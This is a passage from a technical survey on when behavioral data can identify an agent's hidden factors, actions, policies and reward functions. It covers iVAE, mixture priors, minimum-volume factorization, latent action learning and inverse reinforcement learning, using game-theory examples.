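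Discrete actions are a more basic problem, because much of the data on strategies consists of choices such as cooperate or defect. The iVAE theorem does not cover such data, since it needs an injective decoder and a continuum of factor values cannot map one-to-one onto a finite set of actions. The published version of the paper claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

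Ten binary choices in each of five tasks provide at most 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 independent probabilities. An unrestricted nonlinear decoder has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so infinitely many decoders fit those probabilities exactly. Even so, in a simulation with 100 discrete measurements and 10 factors, the iVAE recovered the factors better than an ordinary variational autoencoder did, and Khemakhem and colleagues take this as strong evidence that identification is achievable. But a guarantee would require a different theorem, probably one that restricts the decoder.

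The analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring something continuous, such as how much a player gives or how long they take to decide. For a language model, the analyst may be able to read the probability the model assigns to each action, which is much more informative than the action it chooses.

### Mixture priors

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that the factors can still be identifiable when the conditions vary but nobody recorded them, provided the analyst assumes more about the decoder. In their model, z follows a mixture of normal distributions, as if each observation came from one of several hidden conditions. The decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it is linear plus a constant within each region of the factor space. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation have this form.

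Within one region, the decoder can only shift, stretch and mix the factors, so the data there look like a piece of a normal mixture. The density of a normal mixture is analytic, so a small piece determines the whole mixture. Kivva and colleagues use this to prove that the distribution of the factors is identifiable up to an affine transformation. The analyst does not need to know the number of hidden conditions, and the factors may be dependent within each condition. If the decoder is also continuous and injective, it is identifiable up to the same affine transformation.

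Separating the factors requires two further assumptions. The factors must be independent within each hidden condition, and for some pair of conditions, the ratio of a factor's variance in one to its variance in the other must be different for every factor. For example, if two factors have variances of 1 and 1 in one condition and 4 and 1 in the other, the ratios are 1/4 and 1, and the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and zero point. If the variances in the second condition are 4 and 4, both ratios are 1/4 and this guarantee does not apply.

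This is consistent with the earlier result that models with a single prior are unidentifiable, because that result allows any nonlinear decoder. Kivva and colleagues show that their result requires both the mixture prior and the piecewise-affine decoder. It also fails if the decoder folds the factor space. For example, suppose three equally common groups of players have average generosity −2, −1 and 3, and the analyst sees only how far each offer is from an even split, not in which direction. Groups with averages of −2, 1 and 3 would produce exactly the same data.

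Experiments by Kivva and colleagues suggest that fitted factors are fairly stable on real data. They trained a model of this kind ten times on images of handwritten digits. Depending on the activation function, the correlation between runs averaged about 0.7 when factors were compared one by one, and 0.91 to 0.94 after allowing for a linear transformation. This agreement does not show that the factors are the true ones, since all the runs share the same assumptions. Kivva and colleagues warn that the piecewise-affine assumption fits the networks people use but may not fit the process that generated the data. For agents, relying on an observed condition is usually easier to defend than assuming the shape of an unknown decoder.

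### Sparse mechanisms

Another approach assumes that each change in conditions affects only a few factors. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) trains a variational autoencoder with a penalty on the number of connections between the conditions and the factors. The analyst needs to know which condition produced each observation, but not which factors that condition changed.

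Sparsity can resolve the case in which only the means move. Suppose small stakes shift the means of risk tolerance and cooperativeness by (1, 0), and having a teammate as partner shifts them by (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the shifts are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The true factors need two connections and the rotated ones need four, so a sparsity penalty favors the true ones. But if the real shifts were (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same rotation would turn them into (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and the penalty would favor the wrong factors. The method therefore depends on the assumption that tasks or instructions have narrow effects. The instruction "Be generous" might affect only one disposition, but a change of opponent could easily affect several.

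*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to experiments in which biologists altered genes in individual cells, using the label of each alteration as the auxiliary variable. Gene activity is measured in counts, which don't fit the noise models of the iVAE and the original sparse model, so the paper used a count distribution instead. On two large data sets, models that assumed sparsity transferred better to alterations that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that the assumption is useful, but only indirect evidence that the models recovered the true factors inside the cells, because nobody knows what those factors are.

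*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) used an agent's own actions as the auxiliary variable. The method compares what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. Factors that the action doesn't affect have the same distribution in both cases, so they cancel in the comparison. The effect of the decoder also cancels. In three simple simulated worlds, the method recovered from images alone the factors that the agent could control. These factors, such as positions, described the environment rather than the agent's strategy. To study strategy, an evaluator could treat its own interventions as the actions, the agent's dispositions as the factors, and an unaltered prompt as doing nothing. The paper's theorem would then require each intervention to affect one disposition at a time in the fitted model. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues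 only conjecture that their training procedure leads to such a solution.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, offer a common framework for many of these results. In their models, a condition sets some parameters, the parameters determine the distribution of the factors, and the factors generate behavior. The central quantity is the log-density ratio between two conditions,

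log p(z|u) − log p(z|u₀),

which they call an attribute potential. The subtraction of u₀ in the iVAE proof produces exactly this quantity. Under mild assumptions, two models that agree on all the observed conditions must be linked by a transformation of the factors that turns one model's potentials into the other's. Identifying the factors then means showing that only harmless transformations, such as relabeling and rescaling, can do this. That last step still needs a separate argument for each kind of model.

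In this framework, if conditions shift the factors only along certain directions, an analyst can still identify their components along those directions up to an affine transformation. For example, if every task shifts only risk tolerance, the analyst can recover risk tolerance up to scale and zero point but learn nothing definite about cooperativeness. If every task raises both factors equally, the analyst can recover only their sum.

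Yi and colleagues show that predicting behavior under new conditions can be easier than identifying the factors. In the earlier case where only the means move, if the effects of different changes add up, small stakes and a teammate together shift the true means by (1, 1). The rotated model predicts a shift of (0.71, −0.71) + (0.71, 0.71) = (1.41, 0), which is the same point in rotated coordinates. The two models therefore predict the same behavior, even though their factors have different meanings.

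Without an assumption like additivity, data from tested conditions place no limit on untested ones, because a model can assign any distribution to an untested condition. Yi and colleagues prove a general version for conditions made up of on/off switches. Suppose an evaluator has ten optional instructions, which can form 1,024 combinations. If log densities contain only the instructions' separate effects and pairwise interactions, any two models that agree on the 56 combinations with at most two instructions must agree on all 1,024. The evaluator can test the pairwise assumption by running some of the other 968.

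## What do differences between demonstrators reveal?

When several agents act in the same environment, an analyst can use each agent's identity as an auxiliary variable. Researchers usually record such agents to teach a robot or a program, so they call them demonstrators. The recordings often leave out the actions. For example, a video of a computer game shows the screen but not which buttons the player pressed, so an analyst has to infer the actions before estimating a policy. Depending on the data and the assumptions, differences between demonstrators can reveal the hidden actions, the policies behind them, or features of the environment.

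### Separating the viewer from the television

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The television might be faulty, or someone outside the picture might be using a remote control. Suppose the channel changes half the time. One explanation is that the viewer presses the button half the time and it always works. Another is that the viewer presses it just as often, but only three presses in four work, and the channel also changes by itself a quarter of the time when nobody presses. No amount of video recorded with this one viewer can distinguish the two explanations.

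Schur therefore considers recordings of several demonstrators, each labeled with the demonstrator's identity e. Let o be the current observation, o′ the next one and a the hidden action. Averaging over the actions gives

p(o′|o, e) = Σₐ p(o′|o, a, e) πₑ(a|o),

where πₑ(a|o) is the policy of demonstrator e. Here the exclusion restriction means that identity affects the next observation only through the action, so e drops out of the first factor:

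p(o′|o, e) = Σₐ p(o′|o, a) πₑ(a|o).

All demonstrators now share the same action effects p(o′|o, a) and differ only in how often they take each action. If the channel changes more often for one viewer than another, the two must be acting differently. Equal rates would be less informative, since everyone might be pressing the button equally often.

The exclusion restriction fails if the viewers own different televisions. Suppose neither viewer touches the remote, but one television changes channel by itself 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent of the time. An analyst who relies on the restriction would wrongly conclude that the viewers act differently. The same mistake could occur with recordings of robots that have different motors.

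The equation also assumes that the next observation depends only on the current observation and action. The demonstrators may have longer memories, but the analyst then recovers only each demonstrator's average behavior across histories. A player who defects because of a betrayal five rounds ago would look like a player who sometimes defects at random.

### How many actions?

For each observation o, the equation has the same form, P = TΠ, as the earlier factorization of group behavior into types and shares. Each column of P now holds one demonstrator's distribution over next observations, each column of T holds the effect of one action, and each column of Π holds one demonstrator's policy. The same ambiguity arises because replacing T with TS and Π with S⁻¹Π leaves P unchanged, for any invertible matrix S that keeps all the probabilities valid.

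Schur assumes that the analyst knows the number of actions, k, and that P has rank k. This requires at least k demonstrators, at least k possible next observations, and actions with linearly independent effects. Suppose viewers can also press a remote control with a weak battery, which works half the time. The effect of this third action is halfway between pressing a good remote control and doing nothing. A viewer who always uses the weak one therefore produces the same data as a viewer who presses the good one half the time, and P has rank 2, as if there were only two actions.

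If two actions have identical effects after some observation, even sufficiently diverse demonstrators reveal only the combined probability of those actions after that observation. Likewise, if two types behave identically, demonstrators reveal only the combined probability of those types.

### The minimum-volume criterion

Among the factorizations that fit the data, Schur selects the one with the smallest det(TᵀT). This determinant is the squared volume spanned by the effects, so it is small when different actions have similar effects. This choice therefore gives the actions only as much influence as is needed to explain the differences between demonstrators.

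This criterion recovers the true effects and policies, up to a relabeling of the actions, if the policies are "sufficiently scattered". The proof builds on a theorem by Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). Replacing T with TS multiplies the determinant by det(S)². Under this condition, any S that avoids negative probabilities in S⁻¹Π has |det(S)| of at least 1, and only relabelings have exactly 1. Every factorization that isn't a relabeling of the true one therefore has a larger volume.

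With three actions, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners represent always taking one action. The demonstrators' policies are sufficiently scattered if the polygon they span contains the largest circle that fits inside the triangle and a further condition rules out ties. Suppose six demonstrators each split their choices between two of the three actions in the ratio 75 to 25, and together they cover all six ways of doing so. Their policies are sufficiently scattered, although nobody takes any action with certainty. If the ratio were 60 to 40, the polygon would leave out parts of the circle and the guarantee would not apply, because in this example the more frequent action must have a share above two thirds.

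An older condition, separability, requires a demonstrator at every corner. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to the analysis of images taken at many wavelengths, where researchers assume that each material fills at least one pixel by itself. Sufficient scatter is weaker, but it still requires the points to at least touch every side of the region of possible values, as *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains. For policies, this means that every action must have demonstrators who never take it. If everyone takes every action by mistake 1 percent of the time, the condition fails, although the resulting errors may be small.

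### Two viewers and two actions

With only two actions, the triangle becomes a line segment. The largest "circle" that fits inside a segment is the segment itself, so sufficient scatter requires one demonstrator who always takes the first action and another who always takes the second.

Suppose the button always works and the television never changes channel by itself. The effects of pressing and not pressing, written as the probabilities of a change and of no change, are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). One viewer presses 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Neither policy is at an end of the segment, so the policies are not sufficiently scattered.

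| Explanation | Viewer 1 presses | Viewer 2 presses | Channel changes after a press | Channel changes without a press | det(TᵀT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 75% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Minimum volume | 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |

Both explanations imply that the channel changes 75 percent of the time for viewer 1 and 25 percent of the time for viewer 2. In the correct one, both viewers randomize and the remote control is reliable. The minimum-volume criterion instead selects the one in which neither viewer randomizes and the remote is unreliable.

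The analyst cannot detect the error by collecting more video of these viewers. The recovered policies also pass the check for sufficient scatter, since one recovered viewer always presses and the other never does. With two actions, the criterion always attributes as much of the randomness as possible to the environment rather than to the demonstrators. That is correct if the demonstrators are that consistent, but the analyst cannot confirm this from recordings without actions.

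A few recorded actions could expose the mistake. If an assistant watches viewer 1's hands and sees a single moment without a press, it can rule out the minimum-volume explanation. A viewer who presses 75 percent of the time has only a 0.3 percent chance of pressing in all of 20 observed moments.

Even with the right criterion, an analyst may still not know which action was behind a particular event. Similarly, an analyst who knows what share of players belongs to each type may still not know a particular player's type.

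### One set of labels for every observation

The analyst has to solve this problem separately for each current observation, so the arbitrary labels may not match from one observation to the next. "Action 1" could mean pressing the button during the news and leaving it alone during a film. Higgins and Jochmans had the same difficulty matching types across outcomes.

Schur uses continuity to keep action labels consistent across observations. Schur assumes that the observations form a connected space, that each action's effect changes continuously with the observation, and that no two actions ever have the same effect. An analyst who also requires the recovered effects to change continuously can follow each action from one observation to any other. Two labels could swap only if an effect jumped or two effects coincided, and the assumptions rule out both. The analyst then needs only a small amount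 of labeled action data to learn which action each label refers to at every observation.

In a board game, positions are discrete, so continuity does not link their labels and the analyst needs labeled actions in every position. If the conditions fail for only some observations, the labels still match across the rest, as long as they remain connected.

For finite data, Schur proposes training two neural networks, one for the effects and one for the policies, to fit the recordings while keeping the volume small. The networks could fit the data with several indistinguishable actions or nearly identical demonstrators, so Schur adds a penalty to discourage such solutions, whose strength the analyst has to choose. Schur reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works in practice.

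### Recovering actions from video

Schmidt and Jiang's latent action policy learning (LAPO) recovers actions from video without using the demonstrators' identities. An encoder receives two consecutive frames, x and x′, and outputs a code â for the action between them. A forward model ĝ receives only x and the code, and predicts x′. Training reduces the squared prediction error,

‖x′ − ĝ(x, â)‖².

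The encoder then labels a large collection of videos, and another network learns how likely each code is in each frame. Finally, a small set of videos with known actions is enough to translate the codes into actions.

Lachapelle (2025) asks in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* when the codes correspond to real actions. The same action in the same frame should always receive the same code (determinism), a code should keep its meaning from frame to frame (disentanglement), and different actions should have different codes (informativeness).

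Disentanglement matters most for the final translation. If code 1 means "left" and code 2 means "right" in every scene, one labeled example of each is enough in principle. If the codes swap meanings in some scenes, the translator needs more labeled data to learn where they swap.

Lachapelle adds a penalty to the training objective for any uncertainty in the encoder's choice of code. There must be at least as many codes as actions, and both networks must respond continuously to changes in the frames. The theorem also requires four assumptions about the recordings.

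| Assumption | A case that violates it | What it adds to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of each action changes continuously with the frame | A tiny change in position reverses the controls | Determinism, together with the next assumption |
| Different actions always lead to different next frames | A robot pushes against a wall or stands still, and nothing moves in either case | Determinism, together with the previous assumption |
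| The frames in which demonstrators take a given action form one connected region | Demonstrators turn left only in two separate rooms | Disentanglement |
| For every pair of actions, the regions in which demonstrators take them overlap | Demonstrators always turn left in one room and right in another | Informativeness |

The uncertainty penalty drives the probability of each code to either 0 or 1. A continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the code for an action must stay the same throughout a connected region. The encoder could still use different codes for the same action in two separate rooms. The overlap assumption prevents two actions from sharing a code, because the forward model would then have to predict two different next frames from the same frame and code.

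This method can fail when the policy is deterministic. If a robot always turns left in the kitchen and right in the hall, the forward model can predict the next frame from the room alone. The encoder can then give every action the same code without increasing the prediction error.

If frames run continuously from the kitchen to the hall, Lachapelle's theorem still technically applies, because the two regions share a boundary. A continuous forward model can't make a single code switch abruptly from one action's effect to the other's at the doorway. But a neural network can make the switch very steep, with arbitrarily small prediction error, so an analyst should not rely on the theorem here.

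Differences between demonstrators solve the problem more reliably. If one robot always turns left in the kitchen and another always turns right, the pooled recordings contain both actions in the same place, even though each robot is deterministic. The encoder does not need labels identifying the robots. Without those labels, however, the analyst can recover only an average policy from the pooled recordings, not a policy for each robot.

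### Why discrete codes help

If the code could be any image, the encoder could copy the next frame into it. The forward model would output the code and make no errors, but the analyst would learn nothing about the actions. With only a handful of codes, the encoder cannot describe every possible next frame, so it has to use them for what the current frame does not determine. Lachapelle thinks this analysis explains why discrete codes work well in practice. The paper is purely theoretical, and it leaves open whether the discrete encoder that Schmidt and Jiang used, which outputs one code without probabilities, could still change the meaning of a code abruptly.

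A change that the current frame doesn't predict may not be caused by an action. Lachapelle assumes that the current frame and the action together determine the next frame, which excludes a television that changes channel by itself. If the method were applied to such a television, the code would record whether the channel had changed, whatever the cause. Schur's approach allows for such random events but needs the demonstrators' identities to separate them from actions.

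*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) uses the function f(u) = u² to illustrate the general difficulty. An output of 1 could come from an input of 1 or −1. Similarly, different physical changes can look the same on video, and different actions can cause the same physical change when other events in the environment also differ. In such cases, the video alone does not determine the action.

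### Learning about the environment from diverse skills

Researchers can also create different demonstrators by training a single agent to behave in many distinguishable ways, called skills. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method of this kind, Contrastive Successor Features. Each skill is a vector z of length 1. An encoder φ turns an observation o into features, and the system learns to guess the skill from how the features change, with

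q(z|o, o′) ∝ exp[(φ(o′) − φ(o))ᵀz].

The agent earns a reward of (φ(o′) − φ(o))ᵀz, so it learns to move the features φ in the direction of its current skill z. The skills are known, unlike a viewer's habits, because the training program draws them at random. The state of the environment, s, is unknown. For example, s could be the position of a robot that sees a maze only through a camera.

Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the features φ(o) recover the true state s up to a linear map, meaning φ(o) = As for some matrix A. A single feature may therefore combine the robot's distance east with its distance north.

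The skills, like the auxiliary variable in the iVAE, have to vary in enough independent directions. For a state space with d dimensions, the theorem requires at least d + 1 skills. It also assumes that different states produce different observations, that changes in the state cluster around the direction of the current skill, and that all directions of change are equally common overall. The last two assumptions are hard to verify. Reizinger and colleagues support them with earlier measurements of the learned features, but the theorem requires these assumptions to hold for the true state.

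Diversity here means that different skills lead to different behavior. If an agent acts completely at random whatever its skill, the changes it produces contain no information about the skill. Schur's method has the same limitation, since fifty viewers who all toss fair coins are no more informative than one. In LAPO, by contrast, a single demonstrator who randomizes can be enough, because the method only requires different actions in the same frames.

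### Experiments with simulated robots

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theory in physics simulators, where they knew the true state. They trained three robots (Half Cheetah, Ant and Quadruped) on direct measurements of the state, and also trained the Quadruped on images. To check recovery, they fitted a linear map between the learned features and the true state and calculated R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

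The fit was strong for all three robots trained on direct measurements, both for the features and for changes in them. With images, the fit was still good for the features but only moderate for the changes. The image test is more demanding because an encoder that receives the true state can get a perfect score by copying it, although nothing in the training objective obviously requires it to.

Another experiment varied the number of skills for the Ant, whose state has 29 dimensions. It compared fixed sets of 3, 5, 10, 29, 100 and 500 skills with the usual method of drawing new skills throughout training. The theorem requires at least 30 skills, and small sets did lead to worse recovery. But with small sets the Ant also explored less of its environment, so the experiment does not separate the effect of too few directions from the effect of seeing fewer states. Large fixed sets worked well,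 which suggests that training does not need an endless supply of new skills.

Another test varied the number of learned features from 2 to 40. With far fewer than 29 features, the encoder could not represent the whole state, and recovery was poor. Yet the agent still performed well when it applied its skills to new tasks, and it sometimes did better with fewer features. Good performance on these tasks is therefore not evidence that the system has recovered the true state.

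## Can behavior reveal the goals and beliefs behind a strategy?

An analyst who knows what an agent would do after every history may still not know what the agent wants. One Tit for Tat player might care only about money and have found that reciprocity pays. Another might enjoy punishing defectors, whatever it costs. Both make the same moves in the current game. But if the experimenter charged a fee for each defection, the first might stop punishing and the second might continue.

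Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the policy and works back to the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether knowing the best way to control a system is enough to determine what it minimizes. Knowing the reward function lets an analyst predict how the agent would act if the environment changed, while a copy of the policy shows only how it acts now.

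Behavior alone cannot identify a unique reward function. A reward that is the same for every action in every state makes all policies optimal, so it fits any agent's behavior. Many less trivial rewards can also fit the same behavior.

### Potential shaping

Agents usually care less about rewards that come later. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change the rewards without changing which policies are optimal:

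r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and the "potential" φ can be any function of the state. This change is called potential shaping.

Suppose a person is either outside a partnership (s₁) or inside it (s₂), and chooses each round whether to stay or move. Let γ = 0.9, φ(s₁) = 0 and φ(s₂) = 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out (s₁ to s₁) | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
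| Join (s₁ to s₂) | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | +9 |
| Leave (s₂ to s₁) | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |
| Remain (s₂ to s₂) | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |

Someone who starts outside, joins and then leaves gains 9 in the first round and loses 10 in the second, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the total is zero. Someone who joins and stays forever gains 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which also adds up to 9. The changes cancel because each state's potential is added when the person arrives and subtracted when the next round begins. Only the starting state's potential is left over, so a person who starts inside loses 10 in total, whether they leave at once or stay forever. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers the expected total of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, so it cannot affect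 which policy is best.

But the two reward functions describe very different people. If the original rewards are all zero, the person is indifferent to the partnership, whereas with the added rewards the person loves joining, hates leaving and finds membership slightly unpleasant. No record of choices at this discount factor can distinguish the two.

### A second discount factor

The ambiguity shrinks if the analyst can observe an agent pursuing the same goals under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's theorem on this point assumes that the agent follows the exp(Q/λ) choice rule that Zhu and colleagues used for storks, and that the analyst knows λ. The rule is optimal for an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions. The frequencies of such an agent's noisy choices show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect maximizer's choices show only which action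 is best.

Even with noisy choices, one policy is not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst can pick any value v(s) for each state, meaning the total reward the agent expects from there, and then find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the next states. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined. In the partnership example, there are four rewards and only two independent probabilities.

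Economists face the same difficulty with dynamic discrete choice models. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the standard version of these models is equivalent to IRL with noisy choice. Economists attribute the noise to payoffs that the analyst can't see, but the data look the same either way. Their usual solution is to set the reward of one "anchor" action in each state to a known value, often zero. This makes the answer unique, but not necessarily right. If the person's real rewards are the four numbers in the table, and the analyst assumes that staying put is worth zero in both states, the analyst will conclude that all four rewards are zero. This conclusion fits the person's choices perfectly when γ = 0.9.

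The analyst's model fails when γ = 0.5. Joining and remaining forever is then worth 9 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 8, while staying out is still worth 0. The person with the real rewards therefore usually joins, but the model predicts a 50% chance of joining. Seeing the person's choices at both discount factors would have ruled out the model. More generally, Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under two known discount factors, or in two different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant if the two situations are "value-distinguishing". This means that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, can leave behavior the same in both.

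Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an analyst can check. Let Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two situations, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

(I − γ₁Tₐ¹, I − γ₂Tₐ²)

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The unknowns are the values of the n states in each situation, 2n in all, and one of them always stays free because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. In the partnership example, the matrix for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 has four rows, four columns and rank 3, as required. If the person's choices had no influence on whether they were in the partnership, the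 condition would fail. The future would then be the same whatever they did, so the discount factor would not affect their choices.

Laboratory games make it easy to change the discount factor. If another round follows with probability 0.9, a player who adds up expected payoffs should value the next round at 0.9 times the current one. An experimenter can lower this probability to 0.5 without changing the payoffs. A known final round can also help if the rewards stay the same over time and the analyst knows the value of ending in each state. In the partnership example, two rounds are enough if the person starts outside. Only immediate rewards matter in the last round, so choices there show how much the person likes joining compared with staying out, and leaving compared with remaining. The first-round choice then shows how much better it is to begin the last round inside.

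### What more agents cannot reveal

Some rewards can't be identified however many agents the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a scripted partner's moves are such a variable. The script makes it easier to tell Tit for Tat from Grim Trigger, but the analyst can't tell how much a player enjoys the partner's cooperation for its own sake. A player who gets a bonus of 5 every time the partner cooperates will act exactly like one who doesn't, because neither can affect how often the partner cooperates. If the partner responded to the player's moves, the bonus could make the player much more cooperative.

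Restricting the form of the reward can help identify it. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank condition to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For example, suppose the analyst knows that a player's reward is their own payoff plus some multiple of the partner's payoff. The player's moves affect the partner's payoff even when the partner follows a script, so the analyst can recover the multiple. The bonus for the partner's cooperation does not have this form, so the restriction rules it out by assumption.

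The analyst may also not know the discount factors. Two doctors might disagree about how soon to take patients off a ventilator because one plans further ahead, but patient charts don't record the doctors' planning horizons. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the agents, which at least reveals the mistake, or exactly one reward fits, up to a constant, and it may be false. In the partnership example, where two people share the same rewards, any two different discount factors reproduce their choices exactly, and the recovered rewards generally change with the pair the analyst assumes. A third person's choices would provide a check on those assumptions. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, only a small set of discount factors fitted when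 there were more than two agents, so the data often came close to determining both the discount factors and the reward.

These results all assume finite numbers of states and actions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend part of the theory to general state and action spaces, which include continuous choices such as how much money to offer. Their agent acts in one environment for a fixed number of rounds, and its rewards can differ from round to round. The agent's behavior then identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to rewards in situations that occur with probability zero. They do not extend the theorem about two environments. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, as long as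 the weights are identifiable.

### Agents that may be irrational

So far the analyst has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. People have biases, and a person who fails at something may not have wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst can learn without assuming how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, and a reward function R. The pair explains the policy π if p(R) = π. These are some of the pairs that explain a Tit for Tat player:

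| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead to get as much reward as possible | Money earned |
| Plans ahead to get as little reward as possible | Money lost |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that Tit for Tat prescribes, 0 for the other |
| Plays Tit for Tat whatever the reward is | Always 0 |

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever policy someone trying to help the agent follows, some reward function that fits the agent's behavior makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

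Observing the agent in more environments rules out some of the odd pairs of planner and reward. If the agent changes its action in a given state because the consequences have changed, the planner that looks only at immediate reward no longer fits, unless its reward can also depend on the environment. But no environment or discount factor can distinguish a planner and its reward from the same pair with both reversed. For example, an agent that minimizes a reward for losing money always acts like one that maximizes earnings.

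Preferring the simplest pair does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so the shortest pair that explains a policy can't be much shorter than the policy. The last two pairs in the table add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are always close to the minimum. Reversing both parts of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real goals from their exact opposite.

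The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the right pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the right pair for a human is much more complex than the policy alone, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This may be false for a simple program that searches for the best move, but even then the right pair would be only as simple as the wrong ones.

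### Restricting the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, which they cannot infer from behavior alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

One approach is to allow only a few specific biases. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning, and Hula and colleagues estimated how far ahead players plan in simple economic games. Neither study includes planners that try to fail, which rules out the reversed pair. Another approach is to collect evidence about the planner where the goal is already known. For example, an experimenter could pay people for reaching a target, measure their typical mistakes, and use the result to interpret their behavior in other tasks. This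 works only if they make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody has set them a goal. Asking people what they want also provides evidence, but their answers can depend on the order of the questions.

Any restriction can also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both study this problem. Suppose a person values a prize now at 1 and a larger prize next round at 2, but has a discount factor of 0.4. The larger prize is worth 0.8 to them today, so they take the smaller one. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that they value the larger prize at less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Treating such choices as random errors doesn't solve the problem. Random errors would average out over many choices, but this person makes the same choice every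 time, so more data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong value.

### When a new situation exposes the ambiguity

In Clifton's ultimatum game, an error about the responder's goals can stay harmless for a long time and then become harmful. From past games, an observer can infer only the sum of F, the responder's dislike of unfairness, and I, the expected gain from seeming tough. But only F matters in a game that both players know is the last.

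The proposer's best offer in that last game depends on how likely the proposer thinks each value of F is. Suppose the proposer thinks F is either 0.05 or 0.15. An offer just above 0.15 is certain to be accepted and leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves about 0.95, but only if F is 0.05. The proposer should make the lower offer if the probability that F is 0.05 exceeds 0.85/0.95, or about 89.5 percent. At 90 percent, the lower offer risks refusal but has an expected payoff of about 0.855, only 0.005 more than the higher offer.

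Watching the responder in a few final games would distinguish the explanations, because final games reveal F directly and repeated games reveal the sum. This is like observing an agent at two discount factors, with the final game equivalent to a discount factor of zero. But responders who care about their reputation may suspect that someone is watching and reject low offers even in a supposedly final game. Clifton points out that agents in strategic settings sometimes deliberately act to keep their private information unidentifiable. There are also more explanations to consider than for an agent acting alone, since each player's behavior may depend on what they believe the other player believes. An analyst who can't run the decisive test should at least average over all the explanations that fit, and choose the prior carefully.

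### Recovering a model of the world

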